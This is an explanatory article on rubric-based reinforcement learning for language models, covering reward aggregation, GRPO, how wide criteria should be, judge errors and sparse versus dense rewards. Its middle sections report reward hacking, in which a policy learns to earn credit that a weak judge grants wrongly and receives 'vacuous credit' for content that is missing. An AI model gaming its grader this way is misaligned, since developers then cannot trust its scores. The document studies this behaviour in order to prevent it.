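# Granularity of rubric criteria and penalty items in reinforcement learning from rubrics

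## How a rubric becomes a training reward

Reinforcement learning from rubrics trains a language model on tasks that have no checkable answer. The model in training, called the policy, writes several responses to a prompt. A second language model, the judge, grades each response against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. The grade becomes the reward that the training algorithm tries to raise. The term "rubric" comes from educational measurement, where a rubric turns a marker's general sense of quality into criteria that another marker can apply in the same way. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines rubrics for language models in much the same way, as explicit criteria in natural language that a grader can check one by one.

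Rubrics came into training because the two older sources of reward both have limits on open-ended tasks. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the response, for instance by running unit tests on code or comparing a number with the known answer. Such checks are hard to exploit, and much of the recent progress in mathematical and coding ability came from them, but no program can check a piece of medical advice. For open-ended tasks, developers have mostly used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people choose the better of two responses and a reward model learns to predict their choices. According to Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, this method needs a large volume of comparisons and reduces every dimension of quality to a single preference label, and the reward model can overfit to artefacts such as length and formatting.

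A rubric keeps some of the structure of a programmatic check while allowing for judgement. Each criterion is a small yes-or-no question, so a developer can see which ones a response failed. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rubrics as Rewards* that a verifiable reward is a special case of a rubric, with one criterion, a weight of one, and a program in place of the judge.

### From criteria to a single number

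The same paper gives an example from RaR-Medicine, a set of about 20,000 medical prompts, each with its own rubric. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 50-year-old man weighing 65 kg should receive in the first four hours of treatment for severe metabolic acidosis, an excess of acid in the blood. He has a pH of 7.05, a PCO2 of 15 mmHg, a bicarbonate level of 5 mEq/L and a base deficit of −40 mEq/L. The reference answer multiplies the base deficit by body weight and by 0.3 to get 780 mEq, but recommends only about 150 mEq at first because rapid correction has its own risks. GPT-4o wrote a rubric of seven criteria for this question.

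Here are two invented responses. Response A is short. It applies the formula, shows the multiplication that gives 780 mEq, explains that correcting everything at once could harm the patient, and recommends about 150 mEq over four hours. It omits the blood gas values and doesn't comment on the base deficit. Response B is longer and looks more thorough. It restates all the patient's values, notes that a base deficit of −40 means severe acidosis and calls for caution, and works through the formula to 780 mEq. But it then recommends the full 780 mEq within four hours, more than five times the reference dose, and gives no warning.

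The most common way to score them is what Gunjal and colleagues call explicit aggregation. The judge rules on each criterion separately, and the reward is the weighted average of the verdicts:

$$r(x,\hat{y})=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $\hat{y}$ the response, $k$ the number of criteria and $w_j$ the weight of criterion $j$. The verdict $c_j$ equals 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable between a rubric of seven items and one of twenty.

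| Criterion | Category | Printed weight | Weight in training | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula (base deficit × body weight × 0.3) | Essential | 5 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first 4 hours | Essential | 5 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains that a partial correction avoids complications | Important | 4 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq before noting the adjusted dose | Important | 3 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
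| Reads the base deficit as severe acidosis needing caution | Optional | 2 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Uses the patient's weight, pH, PCO2 and HCO3 | Important | 3 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Avoids giving the full dose without naming the risk of overcorrection | Pitfall | −1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| **Weighted sum, out of 5.3** | | | | **4.3** | **2.7** |
| **Reward** | | | | **0.81** | **0.51** |

The dataset lists whole-number weights, but Gunjal and colleagues did not use them in training. They gave each category a fixed value instead, and gave the response credit for avoiding a pitfall. (The pitfall in the printed example describes the error itself, so the table reverses it to match the training setup.) *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also gives credit for avoiding errors, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) subtracts points for making them.

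Response A correctly scores higher, but Response B still receives about half of the available reward despite recommending a dangerous overdose. One of the verdicts on B is also debatable. The fourth criterion requires the arithmetic and, in the same sentence, a mention of the adjusted dose. B includes the arithmetic but not the adjusted dose, so a strict judge would fail it on this criterion, lowering its reward from 0.51 to 0.38.

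Implicit aggregation replaces the arithmetic with a second act of judgement. The judge receives the whole rubric, category labels included, and gives the response one overall rating from 1 to 10, which the training code rescales to lie between 0 and 1:

$$r_{\text{implicit}}(x,\hat{y})=f_{\phi}\big(x,\hat{y},\{d_j\}_{j=1}^{k}\big)$$

The function $f_\phi$ is the judge model, and $d_j$ is the text of criterion $j$ with its label. No one has to tune weights, but no one can inspect how the judge combines the items either. A judge might give B a 3 because the dose is dangerous or a 6 because most of the list is there, and the formula doesn't determine which. The rating is also coarser, with ten possible values, whereas the weights in the table allow 34 different rewards for this rubric.

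Papers use these two terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) calls its scoring implicit because a small trained judge reads all the criteria in one pass. But that judge returns a verdict on every item, and the verdicts are then combined in a weighted sum, so most of the scheme is explicit by the definitions above.

Explicit weights are also less binding than they look. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define the reward gain of a criterion as the difference between the average score a judge gives to responses that truly meet it and the average it gives to responses that do not:

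$$\Delta_k=\bar{D}_k^{\text{met}}-\bar{D}_k^{\text{unmet}}$$

where the bars denote averages of the judge's scores on criterion $k$. With yes-or-no verdicts, this is the rate at which the judge correctly passes a criterion minus the rate at which it wrongly passes it. The pull of a criterion on the expected reward is $w_k\Delta_k$, so an essential item with weight 1.0 that the judge can barely assess may count for less than an optional one that it always gets right. Using Mistral-7B as the judge on a dataset with true labels, Fan and colleagues measured a mean gain of 0.71 for yes-or-no verdicts with a variance of 0.14, which is a wide spread on a scale where a perfect judge scores 1. Some of that spread is probably noise, since the definition averages over the candidates for a single prompt.

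Fan and colleagues used the true labels to rescale every criterion to the same gain, but on the judge's raw scores this lowered the share of candidate groups in perfect order from 75.3% to 70.3%. Rescaling a criterion that the judge assesses poorly also magnifies the judge's errors on it. Replacing the judge's graded confidence with yes-or-no verdicts had a larger effect in the same experiment, lowering the share from 75.3% to 31.4%. Binary verdicts produce many ties, and the measure counts a tie as a failure whenever one response truly meets more criteria than the other. Ties also matter for training because of what the algorithm does next with the rewards.

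### From the number to an update

Most training runs with rubrics use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. The older standard, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how well a response ought to score. GRPO does without that network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. If the group has $G$ responses with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

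$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in the response receives this same advantage. The update then makes the tokens of above-average responses more probable and those of below-average responses less probable. For each token the algorithm computes the ratio $\rho$ of its probability under the updated policy to its probability under the policy that sampled it, and maximises

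$$\min\big(\rho\hat{A}_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big)$$

Clipping removes any gain from moving a probability more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ in the favoured direction, which keeps single updates small. The original version also penalises the policy for drifting from a fixed reference model, but *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* omits that penalty from its standard runs. After the update, the policy samples responses to new prompts and the cycle repeats.

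Converting a rubric into a reward discards the verdicts on individual criteria, which limits what the rubric can teach. The judge's seven verdicts on response B identify the dose and the missing warning as the faults, but the policy receives one number for the whole text. If B has a negative advantage, training lowers the probability of both its correct multiplication and its dangerous recommendation. Training can separate the two only by contrasting B with many other samples, some of which have the same arithmetic but not the same dose.

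The other is that the advantage is purely relative, so a rubric affects training through the score differences it creates within a group, and its absolute scores matter very little. If fifteen of sixteen responses score like B and one scores like A, the single A gets an advantage of +3.87 and each B gets −0.26. These figures would be the same if A had scored 0.52 instead of 0.81, because the size of the gap cancels out when a group has only two distinct rewards. If one B is grouped with fifteen responses that all share the same lower score, B gets +3.87 even though it contains an overdose. If all sixteen responses score 0.51, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the prompt even though every response would harm the patient.

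Dividing by the standard deviation is contested. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies it as a source of bias because it gives some prompts more weight than others for reasons unrelated to their importance. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that when nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, the standard deviation is small, so dividing by it makes the advantages large. Without the division, the lone A in the example would have an advantage of 0.28, and the size of the gap between 0.81 and 0.51 would again affect the advantages. The same textbook notes that GRPO usually needs many samples per prompt, because it values each response only by comparison with the other responses to the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 per question. Rubric studies tend to draw fewer, presumably because a judge has to read each one.

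### The RaR experiments

Gunjal and colleagues ran this loop, which they call RaR, on the open model Qwen2.5-7B for 300 training steps. The policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and gpt-4o-mini judged them. GPT-4o had written the medical rubrics and o3-mini had written the rubrics for a parallel science set, both using reference answers. The rubrics average 7.5 items. In the medical set, about 31% of items are essential, 34% important, 22% optional and 13% pitfalls.

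The experiments compared several rewards on the same base model. In the simplest, the judge rated each response from 1 to 10 without a rubric. In another, the judge used the same scale but also had the reference answer. The rubric variants used explicit or implicit aggregation.

The medical test was HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, and that a conversation's score is the points a response earns divided by the maximum it could have earned. The benchmark score is the average over conversations. The science test was GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions.

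Implicit aggregation performed best overall, beating direct 1-to-10 scoring by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond in relative terms. These are 2025 results on a small model. The HealthBench figure needs caution because gpt-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and scored the trained policies. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, which may favour a policy trained on them. The smaller GPQA-Diamond gain avoids these problems because multiple-choice answers are either right or wrong, though the ten runs behind the reported accuracy repeated only the test, not the training. The size of the advantage also varies with the judge. In a separate comparison of four judges, training with rubrics gave 27.9% against 25.3% without them when gpt-4o-mini supplied the rewards, 26.7% against 22.0% with a 7-billion-parameter judge, and 25.0% against 24.9% with a 14-billion-parameter judge.

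A further experiment tested how much of the gain comes from the rubric format and how much from the reference answer. It trained policies on HealthBench's own prompts and tested them on 1,000 held-out ones. Policies trained with direct scoring, where the judge had neither a rubric nor a reference answer, reached 23.9%. Showing the judge a reference answer, without a rubric, raised the score to 31.7%. Rubrics written without a reference answer led to a similar score of 32.0%, and rubrics written from one led to 35.9%. The rubric format and the expert content each seem to help on their own, and combining them gave the best result. Training with physician-written rubrics gave 34.8%, slightly below the result for synthetic rubrics written from a reference answer.

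Gunjal and colleagues also tried using the same rubric for every prompt, with four equally weighted criteria: the response is correct, complete, concise and practically useful. This did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. The bicarbonate question illustrates why, since a judge that does not know the safe dose could pass response B on all four criteria. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of broad criteria, because the generic rubric was also shorter and was written without a reference answer.

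Dumitru, Rane and colleagues (2026) later applied the same loop to tool use in *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO*, a report from Scale AI, the company behind RaR. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model to complete multi-step tasks with databases, calendars and similar tools. The reward was the share of essential rubric items that a judge passed, with no credit for optional ones. Coverage of the required steps on the company's benchmark rose from 23.5% for the untrained model to 30.4% after training. This shows that the loop works on such tasks, but it doesn't show how much the form of the rubric contributed.

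RaR mainly compared who writes the rubric and how the verdicts are combined. It gave less attention to the shape of the list, apart from small ablations that dropped the non-essential or the pitfall items. The bicarbonate rubric could have looked quite different. A single broad criterion could cover a safe dose and its justification, or several atomic criteria could test one fact each. The rubric could stop at its two essential items or run to twenty. The reward could be dense, with credit for every item met, or sparse, with credit only when all the essential ones are met. An overdose could lose the response points or merely fail to earn them. Any of these changes can reorder the sixteen responses in a group, and that order is most of what GRPO passes on to the policy.

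## How criterion width affects a model grader's errors

Changing the width of the criteria can change how the responses in a group rank, even when the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose the policy gives a third answer to the bicarbonate question, Response C, which in two sentences recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours and warns that correcting the acidosis faster could harm the patient. C is safe but shows no working. The table shows the scores of Response A (the safe dose, with working), Response B (the overdose) and C on only the dose part of the rubric, written at three widths, with equal weights and a perfect judge.

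| Width | Criterion | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | Works out the deficit, recommends a safe dose for the first four hours and explains why not to give more | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| | **Reward** | **1.00** | **0.00** | **0.00** |
| Atomic | Works out a total deficit of 780 mEq | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| | Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| | Explains that correcting everything at once could harm the patient | 1 | 0 | 1 |
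| | **Reward** | **1.00** | **0.33** | **0.67** |
| Fragments | Mentions the base deficit | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| | Mentions body weight | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| | Uses the factor 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| | Reaches 780 mEq | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| | States a dose in mEq | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | Gives a four-hour period | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | Gives 150 mEq as the dose | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| | Mentions a risk of rapid correction | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| | **Reward** | **1.00** | **0.75** | **0.50** |

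The broad criterion gives the safe short answer (C) the same score as the overdose (B). The atomic criteria put the three responses in a sensible order. The fragments rank B above C, because B meets six of the eight fragments despite getting the dose wrong. If GRPO compared only these three responses, the fragments would give B an advantage of 0 and C an advantage of −1.22, while the atomic criteria would give B −1.22 and C 0.

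Weighting can fix some of this. Splitting each atomic criterion's weight among its fragments gives C 0.67 and B 0.56, which restores the correct order. But B still gets two thirds of the credit for a dose that could kill the patient.

Real judges also make mistakes, and the broad criterion makes mistakes more likely. B contains a correct calculation and calls for caution about the acidosis. A lenient judge could pass B on the whole criterion for these alone, and A and B would then earn the same reward. To make the same mistake with the atomic criteria, the judge would have to pass a response that recommends 780 when the criterion says "about 150 mEq".

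### What judges get wrong

The most detailed evidence on such mistakes comes from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, in which a Scale AI team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts. In each domain, one training run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B, which is stronger but costs more to run. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses against the same criteria, but its verdicts were not used in training. The team counted a credit as wrong when the training judge marked a criterion as met and all three panel models marked it as unmet.

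Every 25 training steps, the team calculated what share of the judge's newly passed criteria, by weight, the panel rejected. They call this share the exploitation rate. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, it rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters were trained on the medical prompts with the weak judge, the rate also rose by about 25 points, so a larger policy doesn't avoid the problem.

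Some of this may be noise. A judge that wavers on unchanged content will produce new credits that are often wrong, and these will make up a larger share of all new credits as real learning slows. But scores on HealthBench, which the training judge did not grade, suggest that noise doesn't explain all of it. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still at 0.316 at step 450.

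To find out why the judges erred, the team collected all 53,447 wrong credits from the four main runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and both sides' explanations, then wrote one sentence on what the judge had failed to enforce. A smaller model then sorted the sentences into six types. The examples in the table are invented.

| Type of error | Share | Example from the bicarbonate question | Does splitting remove it? |
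|---|---|---|---|
| Missing conjunct | 32.9% | The criterion requires a calculation and a dose; the response has only the calculation | Yes |
| Incomplete list | 3.1% | The criterion requires three risks of overcorrection; the response names one | Yes, if each item has its own criterion |
| Missing support | 16.6% | The response recommends a partial correction but omits the required reason | Yes, if the reason has its own criterion |
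| Inferred content | 17.9% | The judge credits a warning about overcorrection because the response calls the acidosis severe | No |
| Concept substitution | 8.3% | The judge accepts a warning about fluid overload instead | No |
| Topical match | 21.1% | The judge accepts any discussion of bicarbonate dosing as the required dose | No |

The first two types are forms of partial satisfaction and together make up 36.0% of the errors. Missing support and inferred content, which both involve treating unstated content as stated, make up 34.6%. The last two types are forms of imprecise matching and make up 29.4%.

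GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed between domains or over the course of training. The team concludes that the errors reflect limits of rubric grading in general. That seems plausible, though the same two models described and sorted every error, and their biases could make the two judges look more alike than they are. The error count is also less certain for GPT-OSS-120B than for GPT-4o-mini. On a separate set of responses graded by human experts, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel models did, so the panel was probably wrong in some of the cases where it disagreed with GPT-OSS-120B.

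### Which errors splitting removes

Overlooking part of a compound criterion was the judge's most common error even though the Scale AI team's grading prompt told it to consider every requirement and to pass a criterion only if the response met all of them. This suggests that such an instruction does not fully replace splitting compound criteria.

When a criterion is split, the weighted sum combines the parts, so the judge no longer has to. If a criterion asks for a calculation and a dose, and the response has only the calculation, two equally weighted criteria give it half the credit. By definition, this removes partial satisfaction errors. It should also catch many cases of missing support, since a required reason or qualification can become its own criterion. These two error types account for 52.6% of the wrong credits.

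That figure is best read as an upper limit on the errors that splitting criteria would remove. A judge that misses a requirement in the second half of a sentence may also wrongly pass it as a separate criterion, for instance by inferring it from something else in the response. The team did not regrade the same responses with split criteria, so no one knows how many of these errors would disappear or become errors of another type.

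The remaining 47% are failures to check a single claim, and narrower criteria do little to prevent them. Very narrow criteria can even make a lax verdict correct under the rubric. A judge that accepts any mention of dosing as the correct dose has made an error, but if the criterion is only "states a dose in mEq", the same verdict is correct. Changing the width also doesn't help with errors that the rubric never mentions, which may be part of why judges working without a rubric still preferred the untrained model in this study.

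### Credit that survives deletion

A more direct way to test whether a judge checks a claim is to remove the claim and grade the response again. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) did this with 1,000 responses that a judge had passed during training. GPT-5.5 edited each response in two ways. The first edit deleted everything that met the criterion and kept the generic statements, while the second, a control, deleted generic statements and kept the required content.

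After GPT-5.5 deleted the required content, GPT-4o-mini still passed 82.0% of the criteria it had passed before, and GPT-5.4-mini still passed 69.8%. In the control, which removed filler instead, they passed 93.1% and 95.0%. Removing the required content therefore lowered GPT-4o-mini's pass rate by only 11 points more than removing filler did. The exact figures depend on how thorough the deletions were, because any remaining trace of the content could justify a pass.

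Fan and Yoon call this vacuous credit. In one of their examples, a patient who has had a stent fitted asks how often to attend check-ups and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the response to ask where the patient lives, but the judge passes a response that only notes that guidelines differ between regions. Splitting the criterion would not help, because it tests only one thing, but a more exact verb does. Fan and Yoon point out that "considers the patient's location" lets such a response through, whereas "asks for the patient's location" describes something the judge can look for.

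MetaRubric, their training method, makes the judge give three scores between 0 and 1 for each criterion: whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is there at all (coverage), and whether the evidence supports it. The lowest score counts:

$$\rho_k=\min\big(u_k^{\text{sat}},\,u_k^{\text{cov}},\,u_k^{\text{sup}}\big)$$

On the dose criterion, Response B would get a high coverage score because it names a dose, but a low satisfaction score because the dose is wrong. A response that omits the dose should get a low coverage score even if the judge is otherwise satisfied. All three scores come from the same judge, so a lenient judge can still get all of them wrong. Separately, a small model answers multiple-choice questions about the required facts using only the response, and the policy earns reward when those answers are correct.

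MetaRubric also rewrites unclear criteria between training stages. It keeps a revision only if the new wording preserves the original requirement and brings the judge closer to reference verdicts on held-out cases. Across several models, MetaRubric scored between 6.0 and 20.4 percentage points higher than ordinary GRPO with a fixed judge on PubMedQA, a test of questions about biomedical research, and between 2.5 and 3.2 points higher on HealthBench-Hard, the difficult part of HealthBench. Because the method also adjusts the weights and adds altered versions of the prompts, these results don't isolate the effect of clearer wording.

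### The smallest meaningful unit

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), from Surge AI, a company that sells expert-written training data, recommends writing each criterion at the smallest meaningful unit, which it calls "maximum viable atomicity". It argues that literally following the usual advice to test one thing per criterion makes the reward worse, because responses that are "confidently wrong in superficially similar ways" then receive credit.

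They don't define "meaningful" any further. One workable test is whether meeting the criterion makes a response better regardless of what else it contains. "Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours" passes this test. "States a dose in mEq" fails it, because stating a lethal dose doesn't make a response better. The test also explains why the dose and the period belong in a single criterion, although they are two facts. Whether 150 mEq is safe depends on how quickly the patient receives it.

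The rule fits the bicarbonate example, but Surge has not tested it in a controlled run. Mehta and colleagues successfully trained a model on rubrics written this way, but did not train another on the same prompts with broader or narrower criteria. Since Surge also sells such rubrics, the rule is best treated as advice from experienced practitioners.

Their procedure for checking criteria is easier to defend, because it tests each one against the judge. After drafting a criterion, its author grades a reference response by hand and compares the verdict with the judge's. If they disagree, the author looks for an ambiguity in the wording and fixes it. The author then edits the response so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. For the dose criterion, the author would replace 150 with 780 in Response A and check that the judge now fails the response.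 This is much like Fan and Yoon's deletion test, but it is done before training and covers every criterion.

The loop reveals problems that are hard to foresee. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge counted "his heart" as a violation. The author fixed this by defining alliteration as the repetition of initial stressed consonant sounds. More general fixes include putting the correct answer into a factual criterion, so that the judge doesn't have to remember it, and splitting criteria that are too broad to grade reliably. Including the answer should reduce topical matches in particular, which splitting does not affect.

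The loop's weakness is that it uses responses from before training. Exploitation rates in the Scale AI runs rose as the policy learned what the weak judge would accept, and the policy may find a way to exploit a criterion after thousands of attempts even if an author's edits did not. Repeating the check on responses from later in training would presumably catch more of these problems.

### Splitting criteria automatically

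Writing and checking criteria by hand is slow, so several groups have tried to automate the search for the right width. The Meta paper *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu et al., 2026) describes one method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition. A language model reads the prompt and eight sample responses and writes a first rubric. If more than two of the eight responses meet a criterion, the model breaks it into finer ones. A filter then removes near-duplicates and any criterion that favours a weak model's responses over a strong model's. The cycle repeats until the filter has rejected 15 proposals. On one benchmark, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20 by the third round.

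Shen and colleagues justify splitting with an upper bound on how often the weighted sum prefers the wrong response. In the simplest case, where all criteria are equally informative and equally noisy, the bound is

$$P(\text{wrong preference})\le\exp\left(-\frac{m\,\mu^2}{2\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho]}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of criteria, $\mu$ is how strongly each one favours the better response, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of its errors and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of different criteria. If the errors are independent, going from 7 criteria to 20 almost triples the exponent. If their correlation is 0.3, the same increase raises the exponent by only about a fifth.

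Four pieces of one calculation tend to pass or fail together, so splitting it adds little information. A fragment that both safe and unsafe responses meet has a $\mu$ of zero and adds none. Shen and colleagues warn that aggressive splitting can produce criteria that track stylistic quirks of the sample responses. They rely on the duplicate filter and the stopping rule to prevent this.

They tested the rubrics on two sets of response pairs, where the judge had to pick the better one. JudgeBench has 350 pairs from knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding tasks. PPE has 10,200 pairs with human preferences from a public chatbot comparison site. These are the percentages of correct choices with GPT-4o as the judge:

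| Rubric given to the judge | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 |
| Written from the prompt and sample responses | 66.8 | 64.7 |
| Split and filtered, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 |
| Split and filtered, weights corrected for correlation | 73.3 | 73.7 |

The main result is a 17.7-point gain on JudgeBench, but most of it comes from letting the rubric writer see sample responses. Splitting and filtering add only 3.2 points, or eleven pairs. PPE provides stronger evidence because it is a much larger set. Splitting and filtering add 6.5 points there, turning a rubric that was worse than using no rubric into one that helps. The experiment does not separate the effect of splitting from that of filtering.

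The method also depends heavily on good samples. When Shen and colleagues replaced the samples from Gemini 2.5 Pro with ones from a small Llama model, the split rubrics with equal weights reached only 54.3% on JudgeBench, slightly less than the judge achieved without a rubric. Sample quality matters because the method measures a criterion's breadth by how many sample responses meet it, not by what it says. If all eight samples recommend 150 mEq, the dose criterion counts as too broad, although it is already atomic. In training, the same criterion might separate a weaker policy's responses very well.

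Shen and colleagues trained policies on 4,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations and compared them on BiGGen Bench, a set of open-ended tasks that each come with their own criteria. Qwen3-4B scored 77.9% before training, 79.2% after training with one-pass rubrics, and 81.3% after training with split and filtered rubrics at equal weights. Llama3.1-8B scored 67.0%, 66.9%, and 68.6% under the same conditions. Correcting the weights for correlation raised the two models' scores to 82.8% and 71.1%. The paper puts more emphasis on the training reward, which rose by up to 160% with the new rubrics and by 10% to 20% with the older kinds. But each policy earned that reward on its own rubrics, so a steeper rise doesn't necessarily mean a better policy.

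In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make rubrics finer by adding stricter criteria without breaking up the existing ones. They produced rubrics for about 110,000 prompts in three stages. First, a model writes criteria for a prompt using a reference response and a list of principles for good rubrics. Next, the pipeline merges the criteria from several models and removes overlaps. Finally, a model compares two excellent responses and adds the stricter criteria, which capture what makes a response exceptional. The paper's example is going from checking whether code is correct to checking whether it handles an edge case with O(n) complexity, meaning that its running time grows at most in proportion to the size of its input.

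To compare their method with RaR, Li and colleagues wrote new rubrics for RaR's own medical questions and trained Qwen3-14B-Base with each version. The model scored 47.7 on HealthBench with the original rubrics and 62.1 with the new ones. Criterion width is only one possible cause of this difference. The new rubrics also came from newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and RubricHub's medical rubrics average more than 30 criteria, at least four times as many as RaR's.

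Criteria generated to be fine-grained can still combine several requirements. The code example contains two, since a program can handle the edge case but do so slowly. The Scale AI team took its rubrics from RubricHub, and one criterion it quotes requires a response to state both that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy and that this dilutes the blood. The errors involving missing conjuncts, a third of the judges' total, therefore came from rubrics designed to be fine-grained.

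### Whether smaller judges need narrower criteria

Shan and Shao (2026) note in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that a rubric is part of the judge's prompt, so its wording and format can affect the scores, as with any other prompt. Smaller judges may be more sensitive to wording and format, and so need more precise criteria, but the evidence is indirect because none of these studies varied criterion width and judge size together.

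The closest evidence on criterion width comes from a test by Gunjal and colleagues. They took practitioner-approved answers to about 3,000 HealthBench prompts, made a deliberately worse version of each, and asked judges of different sizes to score both. Judges of every size picked the better answer more often when shown a rubric, and the smallest judges improved the most. This supports giving small judges a rubric, but it doesn't show how narrow the criteria should be.

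Judge size still matters when rubrics are detailed. Li and colleagues trained the same policy on the same fine-grained medical rubrics with different judges. The policy scored 60.3 on HealthBench when trained with a 7-billion-parameter judge and 66.4 when trained with a 235-billion-parameter one.

In the Scale AI runs, partial satisfaction made up no larger a share of GPT-4o-mini's errors than of GPT-OSS-120B's, which suggests that weak judges do not have particular trouble with compound criteria. Splitting those criteria would therefore remove a similar fraction of either judge's errors. But GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors, so a developer using a weak judge would avoid many more wrong credits by splitting, though many more would also remain.

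## Sparse and dense rewards from the same rubric

The same rubric and judge can produce a sparse or a dense reward, depending on how the developer scores partial success. With 20 equally weighted criteria, an all-or-nothing reward gives 1 to a response that meets all 20 and 0 to any other. This reward is sparse because most responses to a hard prompt get 0. A fractional reward is the share of criteria met, so a response that meets 19 gets 0.95. It is dense because almost any change in the judge's verdicts changes the score.

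According to Shan and Shao, dense rewards speed up learning more than sparse rewards do, but may miss global quality, which sparse rewards capture. With GRPO, much of this trade-off depends on how often the responses in a group get the same reward, and on what makes their rewards differ when they don't.

### How often a whole group ties

If a response meets each of the 20 criteria independently with probability $p$, it meets all 20 with probability $p^{20}$. The probability that no response in a group of eight meets all 20 is then $(1-p^{20})^8$.

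| Pass rate per criterion | Responses that meet all 20 | Groups of eight with no full pass | Groups of eight with only full passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% | 99.4% | 0% |
| 80% | 1.2% | 91% | 0% |
| 90% | 12% | 35% | 0% |
| 95% | 36% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 99% | 82% | 0% | 20% |

When the policy passes each criterion 90% of the time, only one response in eight earns any reward, and about a third of groups contain no success. At 70%, almost every group receives only zeros. Tied rewards make every advantage zero, so the prompt contributes nothing to the update, even though the developer has generated eight responses and collected up to 160 verdicts. In such a group, a response that met 19 criteria affects the policy no more than one that met three.

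Larger groups help only when success is already fairly common. With 64 responses per prompt, almost every group contains a full pass at a 90% pass rate, but only 5% do at 70%.

The fractional reward rarely has this problem. Under the same assumptions, all eight responses earn the same fraction in fewer than one group in 10,000 when the pass rate is 90%, and even less often when it is 70%.

Real criteria are not independent. Those that test parts of the same calculation tend to pass together, which makes full passes more common than the table suggests. Uneven difficulty makes full passes rarer. For example, a policy that always meets 19 criteria and never meets the twentieth has an average pass rate of 95% but never earns the all-or-nothing reward. Grading only one aspect of a response can also produce many ties. In a single-dimension variant of the ProRubric training method, about two thirds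 of groups tied.

Full passes are rare even for large models. Mehta and colleagues report results for 18 models on their ComplexConstraints benchmark, which has 75 prompts and about 21 criteria per prompt. In June 2026 the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every criterion on 40.4% of the prompts. Five models had full-pass rates below 5%, including two at 0%. If the criteria were independent and equally hard, a full-pass rate of 40.4% would correspond to a pass rate of about 96% per criterion.

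The form of the reward therefore affects which prompts are useful for training. A prompt is useful with an all-or-nothing reward only if the policy sometimes meets every criterion and sometimes falls short. With a fractional reward, the responses only have to differ in how many criteria they meet. Mehta and colleagues adjust their prompts so that frontier models sometimes succeed, and rely on the fractional reward to separate responses that all fall short.

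### When a wrong verdict breaks a tie

Dense rewards have the opposite hazard. Suppose eight responses meet the same 18 of 20 criteria, so each should receive a reward of 0.90. The judge wrongly passes a nineteenth criterion for one of them, which raises its reward to 0.95. After GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, this response has an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others has −0.38.

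The all-or-nothing reward gives a group these same advantages when one response meets all 20 criteria and the other seven do not. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the gap (1 in that case, 0.05 here), so the policy learns as strongly from a single mistaken verdict as from a real success. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposes a variant without this division, in which the mistaken verdict would produce an advantage of +0.04 and the real success one of +0.88.

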